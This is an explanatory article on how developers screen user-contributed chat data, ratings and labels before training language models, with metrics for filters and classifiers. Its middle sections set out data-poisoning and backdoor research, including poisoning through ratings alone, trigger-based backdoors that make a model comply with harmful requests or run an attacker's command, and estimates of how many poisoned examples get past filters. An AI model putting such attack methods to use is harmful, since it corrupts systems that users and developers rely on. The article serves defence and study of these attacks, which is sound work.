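# Monitoring and filtering user-provided training data

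## How users' data enters training and what can be wrong with it

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often train them further on user-provided data, which includes conversations, ratings, corrections and labelled examples. A contributor is any person or account that supplies this data. Users provide a lot of it at little cost, and they ask things that hired writers would not think of. But almost anyone can be a contributor. Some send abuse, many are careless, and a few may want to change how the next model behaves. Developers therefore use filters, which are procedures for deciding before training whether to keep an example, remove it or send it to a person for review.

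### From a chat window to a training set

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually full account of how users' data enters training. It describes how the company trained 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the later versions trained partly on users' chats.

When a user talks to one of these characters, the service logs the conversation along with what the user did next, and automatic checks screen it for unsafe content and identifying details. Far too many conversations remain, so software groups them by similarity of meaning and removes near-duplicates. To balance the sample, no single character may supply more than 3% of it, and at least 10% must be opening exchanges. Trained annotators then rank alternative replies and rewrite poor ones. For part of the training set, Meta keeps only the user's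 side of the conversation. Its models generate several new replies, and a scoring model picks the best to replace the one the user saw.

After training, a new version must pass automated tests and a review by testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. Meta then typically gives it 10% of traffic for a week and compares it with the old model on another 10%. In version 12's live test, one of the two measures of engagement fell by 2.9%, although Meta's scoring model had rated its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users. On internal prompts, the figure was only 43.7%. The team had optimised too heavily for its own scoring model's ratings, a failure that involved no malicious users. It now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

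Other developers update their models much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle at the coding tool Cursor that takes about five hours, from collecting users' reactions to releasing an updated model. At that pace, people can read only a small fraction of the data.

Training on users' data depends on permission, which the large companies ask for in different ways. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out. It does not train on Temporary Chats or, by default, on business customers' data. Anthropic requires users of its Claude chatbot to choose whether to allow training. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it keeps chats for five years if the user allows training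 and for 30 days if not. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists safety review as a separate ground, under which the company may use flagged conversations to train its safeguards team's models. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* ties training to a setting called Keep activity. While it is on, Google can train its models on chats, and human reviewers grade some responses and suggest better ones. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on individual users' interactions with Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. Its business plans are exempt.

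Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can open more of a user's chats to training than their settings suggest. OpenAI may train on the entire rated conversation even if the user has opted out. Google collects the last 24 hours of chats along with any feedback, even if the user has turned off the Keep activity setting. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

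Privacy measures can also make screening harder. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that the company unlinks chats from user IDs before using them. Unless the chats keep some pseudonym for the user, any check for many odd examples from one account has to happen before the IDs are unlinked.

### What the contributor controls

How much harm a contributor can do depends partly on which parts of a training example they write. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) distinguishes direct submission, where contributors write both the prompt and the response, from hosted interaction, where they write only the prompt and the developer's model writes the response.

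ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chatbot conversations, is an example of direct submission. The team behind Vicuna, an early open chatbot, fine-tuned a model on conversations it gathered through the site's public interface, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). A posted transcript doesn't guarantee that a chatbot wrote the replies attributed to it.

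OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write both the user's prompts and the assistant's replies, then label and rank one another's work. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 people produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. When several volunteers marked a message as spam, the system removed it automatically. Human moderators reviewed messages labelled as hateful, sexual or otherwise against the guidelines. The project kept deleted messages but did not export them for training.

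Two large research collections came from hosted chatbots. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who accepted a data agreement and then confirmed a second time. They collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses, without requiring accounts, and removed names, phone numbers and other personal details before release. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered a million more from a site serving 25 models, where users consented through the terms of use. They kept unsafe conversations on purpose, with a moderation tag on each message, so that others could study them. Contributors to both collections wrote only the prompts, but this still gave them some control over the responses, since a person can ask a model to write nearly anything.

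A user who contributes ratings controls both the prompt and the rating. On Chatbot Arena, one of the sources of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes. The visitor cannot write either answer, but can choose a question for which the worse answer suits their purpose and then vote for that answer.

Implicit signals are signs of approval or disapproval that users give without being asked. Cursor records whether an edit by its model stays in the user's code and whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied. Meta has used whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Such signals are plentiful, but developers have to decide what they mean, and the way they handle awkward cases can make the model worse. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model had issued a malformed command. Discarded examples carried no penalty,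 so training began to favour malformed commands on tasks where the model was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

Paid labelling gives outsiders the least opportunity to influence the data, because the developer picks the workers, writes their instructions and can check one worker's labels against another's. Nie and colleagues made annotators' rankings their main training signal because they could closely control the rankings' quality, while users' reactions stayed "inherently noisy despite extensive filtering".

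### Two ways of training on it

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. The developer starts with a model already trained on a vast body of text and gives it example prompts paired with responses. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each word of a response slightly more probable in its position. Over many examples, the model picks up the manner and content of the responses, including their mistakes. These datasets often contain only thousands of examples, compared with billions of pages in the original training, so each example has more influence. Raw user data can work surprisingly well. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on unfiltered WildChat conversations, and it scored 6.35 out of 10 on a standard chatbot test, compared with 6.13 for Vicuna.

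Preference training uses judgements, such as a vote for one answer over another, to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. In the common version, which Kilcher and colleagues describe, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict how people would rank answers. The chatbot then produces answers, and training makes those with high predicted scores more likely. Other methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the votes. Either way, a contributor can influence the chatbot without writing any responses. With a reward model, that influence can also spread, because a slanted set of votes can change the scores of answers to questions the voters never saw.

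### Poison, abuse and noise

Poisoned data is data that someone supplies on purpose to change what a model trained on it will do. For example, a contributor might submit several hundred courteous, accurate answers to cooking questions, and recommend one brand of pan in every answer that mentions a certain town. A model that learns the pattern has a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, here the name of the town. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "clean label" for attacks in which every altered example would look correctly labelled to a human checker. Experimenters have shown that such attacks can work with few examples.

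Abusive data is hateful, harassing, sexual or otherwise harmful content, whether or not its author was thinking about training. A typical example is a user who sends a chatbot sexual messages for amusement. Of the user messages in WildChat that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as toxic, 88.5% were classed as sexual. The same data can be both abuse and poison, as when users steered Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016.

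Noise is wrong or useless data from people who mean no harm. When Zheng and colleagues sorted 100,000 of their conversations by topic, two of the 20 groups contained many prompts built on the same template, which someone had probably submitted in bulk with a script. Noise also includes corrections to things that were already right.

Noise, abuse and poison need different remedies. Removing duplicates and collecting several opinions often reduces noise, because honest mistakes in different directions partly cancel. Averaging does not remove the effect of a coordinated group, whose contributions all push in the same direction. Abuse usually shows in the words themselves, so a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) can find much of it. Poison may be politer and better written than the average honest contribution, so a search for offensive words will miss it.

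Abusive messages that would be harmful for a model to imitate can still be useful for training a model to detect abuse, so deleting them is not always best. Zheng and colleagues took the 1,000 most strongly flagged messages in each of five categories, added 1,000 ordinary ones and some general conversations, and trained a small model to moderate content. On a deliberately hard set of 110 messages, most of them toxic ones that an earlier OpenAI filter had missed, the model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. The far larger GPT-4 scored 0.71. Anthropic's rule about flagged conversations also allows this use.

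### Approval is weak evidence of quality

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether users' praise and complaints separate good answers from bad ones in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations by hand as praise, complaint or neither. Late in long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, but praise was rare. They then used a language model to find feedback in many more conversations, and compared the prompts that led to praised answers with random prompts.

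The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. In one conversation in the paper, a user congratulated a model on a jailbroken answer, which the user had obtained by getting around the model's safety training. A system that simply rewarded approval would have learned to give more answers of that kind. Praised prompts were the lowest in quality in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many visitors come to test models, but the highest in WildChat.

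Training on approval and disapproval alone barely changed Vicuna's score on a test of short questions and lowered its score on a harder test built from real requests. Mistral-7B, a weaker model, improved on both tests.

Users' disapproval is no more reliable a signal than their approval. *WildReward* (2026), which builds a reward model from users' reactions, notes that people often respond negatively when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request.

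The text of a user's complaint can help a model correct its answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, gave models faulty answers to revise, with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. They argue that earlier work undervalued feedback because it used language models as judges. When only the revision made with feedback solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision just 34% to 54% of the time.

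That is a fair challenge to the pessimism of Liu and colleagues, but it does not show that a thumbs up is useful for training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left praise out of their experiment, and they tested revising an answer, not training on it. They also set aside more than half of the complaints because a model judged that only 47.9% contained something that should apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan, the complaint is valid for that user but does not show what other people asking for a pasta recipe want. On real conversations, human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem.

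### How to measure a filter

Any filter lets some bad examples through and flags some good ones by mistake. If 10 out of 100 examples are bad and a filter flags 17, at least 7 of the flagged examples are good.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good examples | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of bad examples that the filter flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The false positive rate is the share of good examples that the filter flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%.

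Precision depends heavily on how common bad data is. If the same filter screens 10,000 examples and only 10 are bad, it still catches 8, but it also flags 999 good examples, so precision falls below 1%. This helps poisoners who contribute only a few examples, because someone has to either review the false alarms or throw away good data.

Recall is harder to measure, since nobody can count the bad examples that every check has missed, but a second filter can reveal some of what the first missed. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over WildChat. One flagged 8.12% of user messages and the other 6.05%. Both flagged 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.46%. When the researchers checked by hand, most of the messages that only one classifier had flagged were toxic, so each classifier missed many toxic messages that the other caught.

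The same measures apply to any automatic sorting of user data. On the fully annotated conversations, Liu and colleagues' feedback detector had a precision of 61% and a recall of 36%. It missed almost two thirds of the feedback, which is a reason to treat their large-scale comparisons as rougher than their hand-annotated ones.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is high only when both are high. The filter in the table scores 0.59. Furukawa and Oprea tested existing detection methods on poisoned examples that looked like ordinary questions and answers. The best method scored 0.378 and missed most of the poisoned examples.

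## What poisoned contributions have been shown to do

Experiments show that a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to change a model, at least in some ways. This matters because filters miss many poisoned examples. In 2023, Wan, Wallace and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of T5, an early Google language model. As few as 100 examples made the model treat words and phrases of the attacker's choice as negative, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). For that attack, the attacker must be able to write whole training examples. Most users of a commercial chatbot cannot do that, but they can rate its answers.

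### Poisoning through ratings alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasons developers had for thinking ratings were fairly safe: honest ratings would outweigh malicious ones, and preference training seemed to change a model's tone and manners more than its knowledge.

The attacker can only type prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement and otherwise a true one, then votes for the false one. The researchers simulated this feedback, mixed it with ordinary preference data, and used the mixture to train an open model with 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They mainly used a method that learns from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of individual answers.

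One of the false claims was about an invented animal. Given two options, the original model chose the false claim 5% of the time and otherwise answered correctly that there was no such animal. After training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, it chose the false claim 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. The test questions contained none of the attacker's instructions, so the change had carried over to ordinary questions. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

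The researchers also tested fake financial news. The original model was already unreliable, picking the false headline 34% of the time. That rose to 73% with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, and one determined person could submit 100 ratings.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. On open-ended questions about the invented facts and the fake news, models trained on up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 went back to their original answers. In a preliminary run where half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of answers, but an outsider is unlikely to supply half of a busy service's feedback.

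It was easier to make the model write insecure code. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does occasionally than to make it contradict what it has learned. If they are right, ratings that reinforce a model's existing faults are a more pressing problem than ratings that promote invented facts.

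The training method also matters. The researchers repeated the invented-animal test with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They report 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call these effects "comparable" to the earlier ones, but 11% is far below the earlier 51%, so the result is better evidence that some methods resist this attack than that all are equally exposed.

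Preventing contributors from writing the answers also helps a great deal. When the researchers put 200 examples with false answers straight into the training data, as direct submission would allow, the model chose the false claim in 97% of two-option questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. The same 200 examples had no lasting effect on open-ended answers when the attacker could only prompt the model and rate its answers.

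Nobody has shown that the attack works on a large commercial model. Its first step works on GPT-5, which produced the false statement 43% of the time when the researchers prompted it as the attacker would. The researchers could not test whether rating those answers would change GPT-5, and a real service may have safeguards that their simulation lacked.

### Why honest data does not dilute a backdoor

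In the fake news test, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues have the strongest evidence on this question. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They used a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

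The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Those documents stood in for pages from the public web. Users' data more often enters at the fine-tuning stage, where Souly and colleagues found the same pattern. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the Llama models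 still behaved normally.

This undermines the assumption that enough honest data will dilute the poison. Dilution works when honest and dishonest contributions bear on the same question. For example, 10 unfair ratings of a restaurant barely move the average if 990 others are fair. But a backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in honest data. In the cooking example, a million honest answers that never mention the town would not stop the model recommending the pan. Hillel and colleagues similarly attribute their result to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in one direction, while most clean feedback pushes in unrelated directions and so does not cancel them.

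As a service grows, the attacker's task therefore stays the same size while the defender has more data to screen. If 250 of the examples are poisoned, a filter with 80% recall lets only 50 through, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiment. But an attacker who knew about the filter could send 1,250 examples and expect 250 to get through. Vasilios Mavroudis, a researcher who worked with Souly, told Fortune (2025) that defenders should stop relying on dataset size alone.

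An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem. That kind of poison has to compete with all the honest data, and its share matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with different shares of poison and compared them with clean models. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. On clean text, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

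Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Both numbers changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Under this formula, doubling the honest data while the amount of poison stays the same reduces the damage. The researchers used larger shares of poison than studies of backdoors do, because they were looking for general damage.

The 250 figure is not a universal threshold either. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests. More complicated behaviours may need more examples. They trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters. They also did not check whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a raw model into a chatbot.

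### What survives later training

Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

Other backdoors last longer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the original training text and kept all later training clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter agent. When the trigger was a rare string, the larger agent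 did so on only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks.

So a backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning and preference training, and it can involve actions as well as words. But this attack used far more poison than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Its poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while the 250 documents contained about 420,000. The attack still worked some of the time with 0.0005% poison, or about 500,000 tokens.

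Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect of a different kind of poison. They added text that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger, to the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the models came to favour that company. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

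Larger models therefore retained the poisoned behaviour more than smaller ones in one study and less in the other. The trigger may explain the difference, because clean training can correct a general preference that shows up in ordinary answers but rarely affects behaviour that appears only with a trigger. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

A backdoor that seems to be gone may also come back. Developers often fine-tune a model on example answers and then train it on preferences, and users may supply data for both stages. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues tested the effects of poisoning both.

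In one experiment, the fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these (2%) created a trigger that made the model comply more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced the trigger's success rate to almost zero. A developer who tested the model at that point would probably conclude that the backdoor was gone.

The researchers then also poisoned some of the preference data, using the same trigger. The effect depended on the training method. With DPO, the effects of poisoning the two datasets added up. On the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 1.5% of the preference data and none of the fine-tuning data gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 1% of the preference data and 0.5% of the refusal examples gave 100%. The attacker's gain was modest because poisoning the preference data alone already succeeded most of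 the time.

The effect was more striking with a separate reward model. Reversing 5% of the preferences or poisoning the fine-tuning data did almost nothing alone, but doing both restored the backdoor in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, though not in the smallest model.

A developer who checks conversations and ratings separately could therefore find each harmless and still end up with a backdoored model. The risk comes mainly from a single attacker, or a coordinated group, with access to both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers with different triggers, the later stage's poison dominated and the earlier trigger had little or no effect. They also found that a clean round of DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reward model kept the backdoor from returning.

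### Who poisons data, and why

Graf and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to reach a model's users, by getting the model to repeat a claim or recommend a product, from those who want to damage the model.

Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, says in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that brands already try to influence what AI systems say about them, in much the same way as poisoning works. A marketer who posts hundreds of glowing reviews may not think of it as an attack.

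The best-known campaigns of 2026 come from opponents of AI. Poison Fountain, which began in January, asks website owners to add hidden links that lead AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages for training) to poisoned data. The data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). On the project's website, its members call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want to "inflict damage" on it. An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies.

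SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* notes that the project is encouraged by research showing that small amounts of poison can work. Much of that research is about backdoors, though, and the finding that 250 documents are enough to plant one does not apply to faulty code with no trigger, which has to compete with all the working code in the training data. Landymore reports no measured effect on any model, and writes that it is unclear how many websites will take part and whether AI companies can easily remove the data.

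The Reddit group r/poisonai, which some reports call r/poison, tries to get false stories into AI systems. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. In June its members posted a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies after his vice president bit him. The search engine DuckDuckGo then repeated the story in its AI-written summaries. AdNews reports that the error has since disappeared. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the group "clearly satire".

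The hoax put a false story into DuckDuckGo's AI summaries within three weeks of the supposed death, but it does not show that anyone changed a model's training. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) explains that DuckDuckGo's AI runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and that its summaries draw on material from the web. The models most likely summarised recent posts that the search had found. Filtering the training data would not have prevented that, and correcting the summary did not require retraining.

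A poisoning campaign first has to get its material into the training dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of this for comments posted on public web pages. In a large sample of pages, 3.4% had comment sections. When the researchers simulated adding poisoned comments to those pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of a typical training pipeline. Together, these rates give any one page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the data with a poisoned comment. An attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting.

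The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot's users. If a service trains on one conversation in 100 and its filters stop half of the poisoned ones, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned examples in the training set would have to hold about 50,000 conversations. One person couldn't type that many by hand, but a script with enough accounts could generate them.

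## Screening each example by its content

Content screening evaluates each contribution by its text, regardless of who sent it. Developers run quick checks on everything and save slower ones for harder cases. A typical pipeline removes duplicates and personal data, applies word rules, runs a trained classifier, uses a language model to review what the classifier flagged, and sends uncertain cases to people. These checks mainly catch abuse. Finding poisoned examples that look harmless requires statistical methods.

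### Duplicates, personal data and word lists

Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, software gives each pair of contributions a similarity score, for example the share of short word sequences they have in common, and keeps only one of any pair above a threshold. Engineers set the threshold by reading pairs on either side of it. If it is too low, the software deletes different questions that happen to have similar wording, and if it is too high, someone can flood the dataset with copies by using a script that changes a few words each time. The software usually misses full paraphrases in both cases.

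The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives another reason for this step, which is that language models tend to memorise text they see repeatedly. Beam's developers also removed sexual content and sensitive personal details from the training text, and they plan to add detectors for individual harms later.

Software searches for personal data by looking for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, and often uses a trained model to spot names. The software marks the specific text instead of scoring the whole example, so the developer can blank out a phone number and keep the rest of the example. It tends to miss details that identify someone only in combination, such as an unusual job and a small town.

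Word rules flag any text that contains a word from a list, so the score is a count and the threshold is usually one. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) points out that such lists miss harmful pages that avoid the listed words and remove harmless pages that quote or discuss them. What gets flagged also depends on the list. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tests two lists on web pages that mention well-known people. One matched mostly pornographic terms, and the other matched mostly terms related to race and misogyny, though its five most frequent matches included the phrase "married to".

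### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples to score how likely each new text is to be abusive, often on a scale from 0 to 1. To set the threshold, the developer runs the classifier on a sample that people have labelled and compares recall and precision at several thresholds. The best threshold depends on what happens to the flagged text.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) inserted short reflections on the values at stake into flagged documents instead of deleting them. False alarms did little damage, so the researchers set a low threshold for their classifier, which flagged 4.7% of documents. They had a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-read 975 documents from the classifier's most severe category. Claude put only 2.7% of them in that category and rated 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were website registration records, chemical safety sheets and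 source code. Deleting everything in that category would have removed mostly harmless text. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it could not show how many harmful ones the classifier had missed.

Classifiers also do badly on text unlike their training data. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, collected 10,166 messages that people had sent to the Vicuna chatbot, of which 7.1% were toxic. They tried several existing tools on the messages that people had labelled:

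| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| HateBERT, an open hate speech classifier | 6.3% | 77.3% |
| Small model trained on ToxicChat's own messages | 75.9% | 68.7% |

HateBERT was no more precise than picking messages at random. The researchers attribute this to the difference between chatbots and social media, the source of most earlier training data. People on social media state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and some disguise harmful requests in innocent language. OpenAI's tool caught only 10.5% of these disguised requests, while the model trained on ToxicChat caught 83.5%. The same small model trained on six older datasets combined had a recall of 37.2%. Companies have updated their tools since 2023, but a developer still has good reason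 to label a few thousand messages from their own service before relying on anyone else's classifier.

### Text about harm and text that does harm

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts text into three levels. Safe text has nothing to do with a harm, "topical" text discusses one without promoting it, and toxic text promotes it or helps people do it. The topical level suits text such as an article about preventing suicide, which fits poorly into the two categories, safe and toxic, that many classifiers use. The paper's classifier, HarmFormer, assigns one of the three levels for each of five kinds of harm.

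The researchers, who work at Microsoft, used 491 web pages labelled by two experts to develop and test a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They then used the prompt to label three million pages and trained HarmFormer on about 250,000 of them. HarmFormer has only 149 million parameters, so it takes much less compute to run than GPT-4o. The table shows how well HarmFormer picked out toxic text.

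| Kind of harm | Topical example | Toxic example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | History of riots | Promotion of racial hatred | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | Study of conspiracy theories | Health disinformation | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Sexual | Sexual health advice | Graphic sexual exploitation | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | Cybersecurity advice | Guide to financial fraud | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
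| Self-inflicted harm | Addiction recovery programme | Romanticised suicide | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| All toxic text | | | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

HarmFormer's overall F1 score of 0.85 measures how well it reproduces the GPT-4o prompt's labels, not human labels. The prompt scored 0.83 against the experts' labels. On a separate OpenAI test set of 1,680 short texts, HarmFormer scored 0.73. That was better than Perspective API (0.66) and Meta's Llama Guard 3 (0.66 to 0.70, depending on its instructions), but below the prompt's 0.80.

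Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that reported a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. So, at least for hate, the classifier is still unreliable at distinguishing reporting from endorsement, which it was built to do. It also misses more than half of the toxic pages in that category. It does much better on sexual content, which made up most of the flagged messages in WildChat. A developer would have to retrain it for chat, since it was trained on English web pages.

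The same researchers found that keyword filtering misses a lot of toxic content. C4 and FineWeb, two popular web datasets whose makers had already removed pages with hateful and sexual keywords, were still 2.1% and 3.9% toxic when measured with the prompt, compared with 4.1% for raw web pages.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can apply a written policy without special training. It receives instructions that define each category, along with the contribution and often the surrounding conversation. It returns a label or score, sometimes with a reason. Because the model costs much more to run per example than a small classifier, developers often use it only on text that the classifier has flagged. Used this way, it cannot catch anything the classifier missed.

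Developers tune the judge's instructions by comparing its verdicts with human ones, but instructions tuned for one model may not work as well on another. Mendu and colleagues wrote their prompt for GPT-4o, with which it scored 0.83. It scored 0.64 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with Google's Gemma 2 27B. A developer who switches to a new judge therefore has to measure its accuracy again.

Small gains from tuning a judge can also be noise. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tuned a judge to rate the reflections it had inserted into documents. Over about 50 revisions of the instructions, the judge's agreement with human reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But running the same instructions twice could change the result by about 0.13, so the researchers ignored small improvements.

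Ngo and colleagues scored documents using a language model's probabilities instead of asking it for a verdict. They wrote hateful sentences, added each one to the opening of a document, and measured the probability the model assigned to that continuation. A high probability suggested that the document expressed similar views. When 11 colleagues read a sample of documents from the top 10% of scores, they judged 9.4% harmful and 83% harmless. Only 0.66% of the remaining documents were harmful, but that group was nine times as large, so it still contained almost 40% of all the harmful documents. The researchers chose a higher threshold that removed only 3.7% of the data.

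### Sending uncertain cases to people

Developers use the automatic scores to decide which contributions people should read. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trained three classifiers, averaged their estimates of how likely each prompt was to be harmful, and sent prompts with averages between 0.35 and 0.65 to human annotators. A filter could use the same range, keeping contributions that score below it, removing those that score above it, and sending the rest to human reviewers.

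Lin and colleagues had people read every message except those with very low toxicity scores from Perspective API. They first labelled 720 messages by hand and compared the labels with the tool's scores. Skipping messages that scored below about 0.04 cut the labelling work by around 60% and would have missed only 1 of the 48 toxic messages in the trial. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, the same tool caught only 2.7% of toxic messages, so a poor filter can still be useful for deciding what people should read.

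Both approaches miss harmful messages that get a very low score, because no person reviews them. To find these, a developer has to add a random sample of apparently safe messages to the review queue. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. Lin and colleagues had two annotators read each message and discussed every conflict, then used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages that both annotators had missed.

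### Why a second filter helps less than expected

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 contributions, of which 5,000 are abusive, and its filter has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate. The filter catches 4,750 abusive contributions and wrongly flags 19,900 of the 995,000 good ones. Its precision is therefore about 19%, since 4,750 of the 24,650 flagged contributions are abusive. Reading all the flagged contributions at 30 seconds each would take one person about 205 hours.

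The developer could add a second filter of equal quality and remove only what both flag. If the two make independent errors, the second filter also flags 95% of the 4,750 abusive contributions, but only 2% of the 19,900 good ones. Precision rises to about 92%, while recall falls to about 90%.

Filters seldom make independent errors, however. If they have a false positive rate p and their errors have a correlation ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the share of good examples that both flag is

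p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 2%, a correlation of 0.39 raises this share from 0.04% to 0.80%. That is 20 times as many false alarms.

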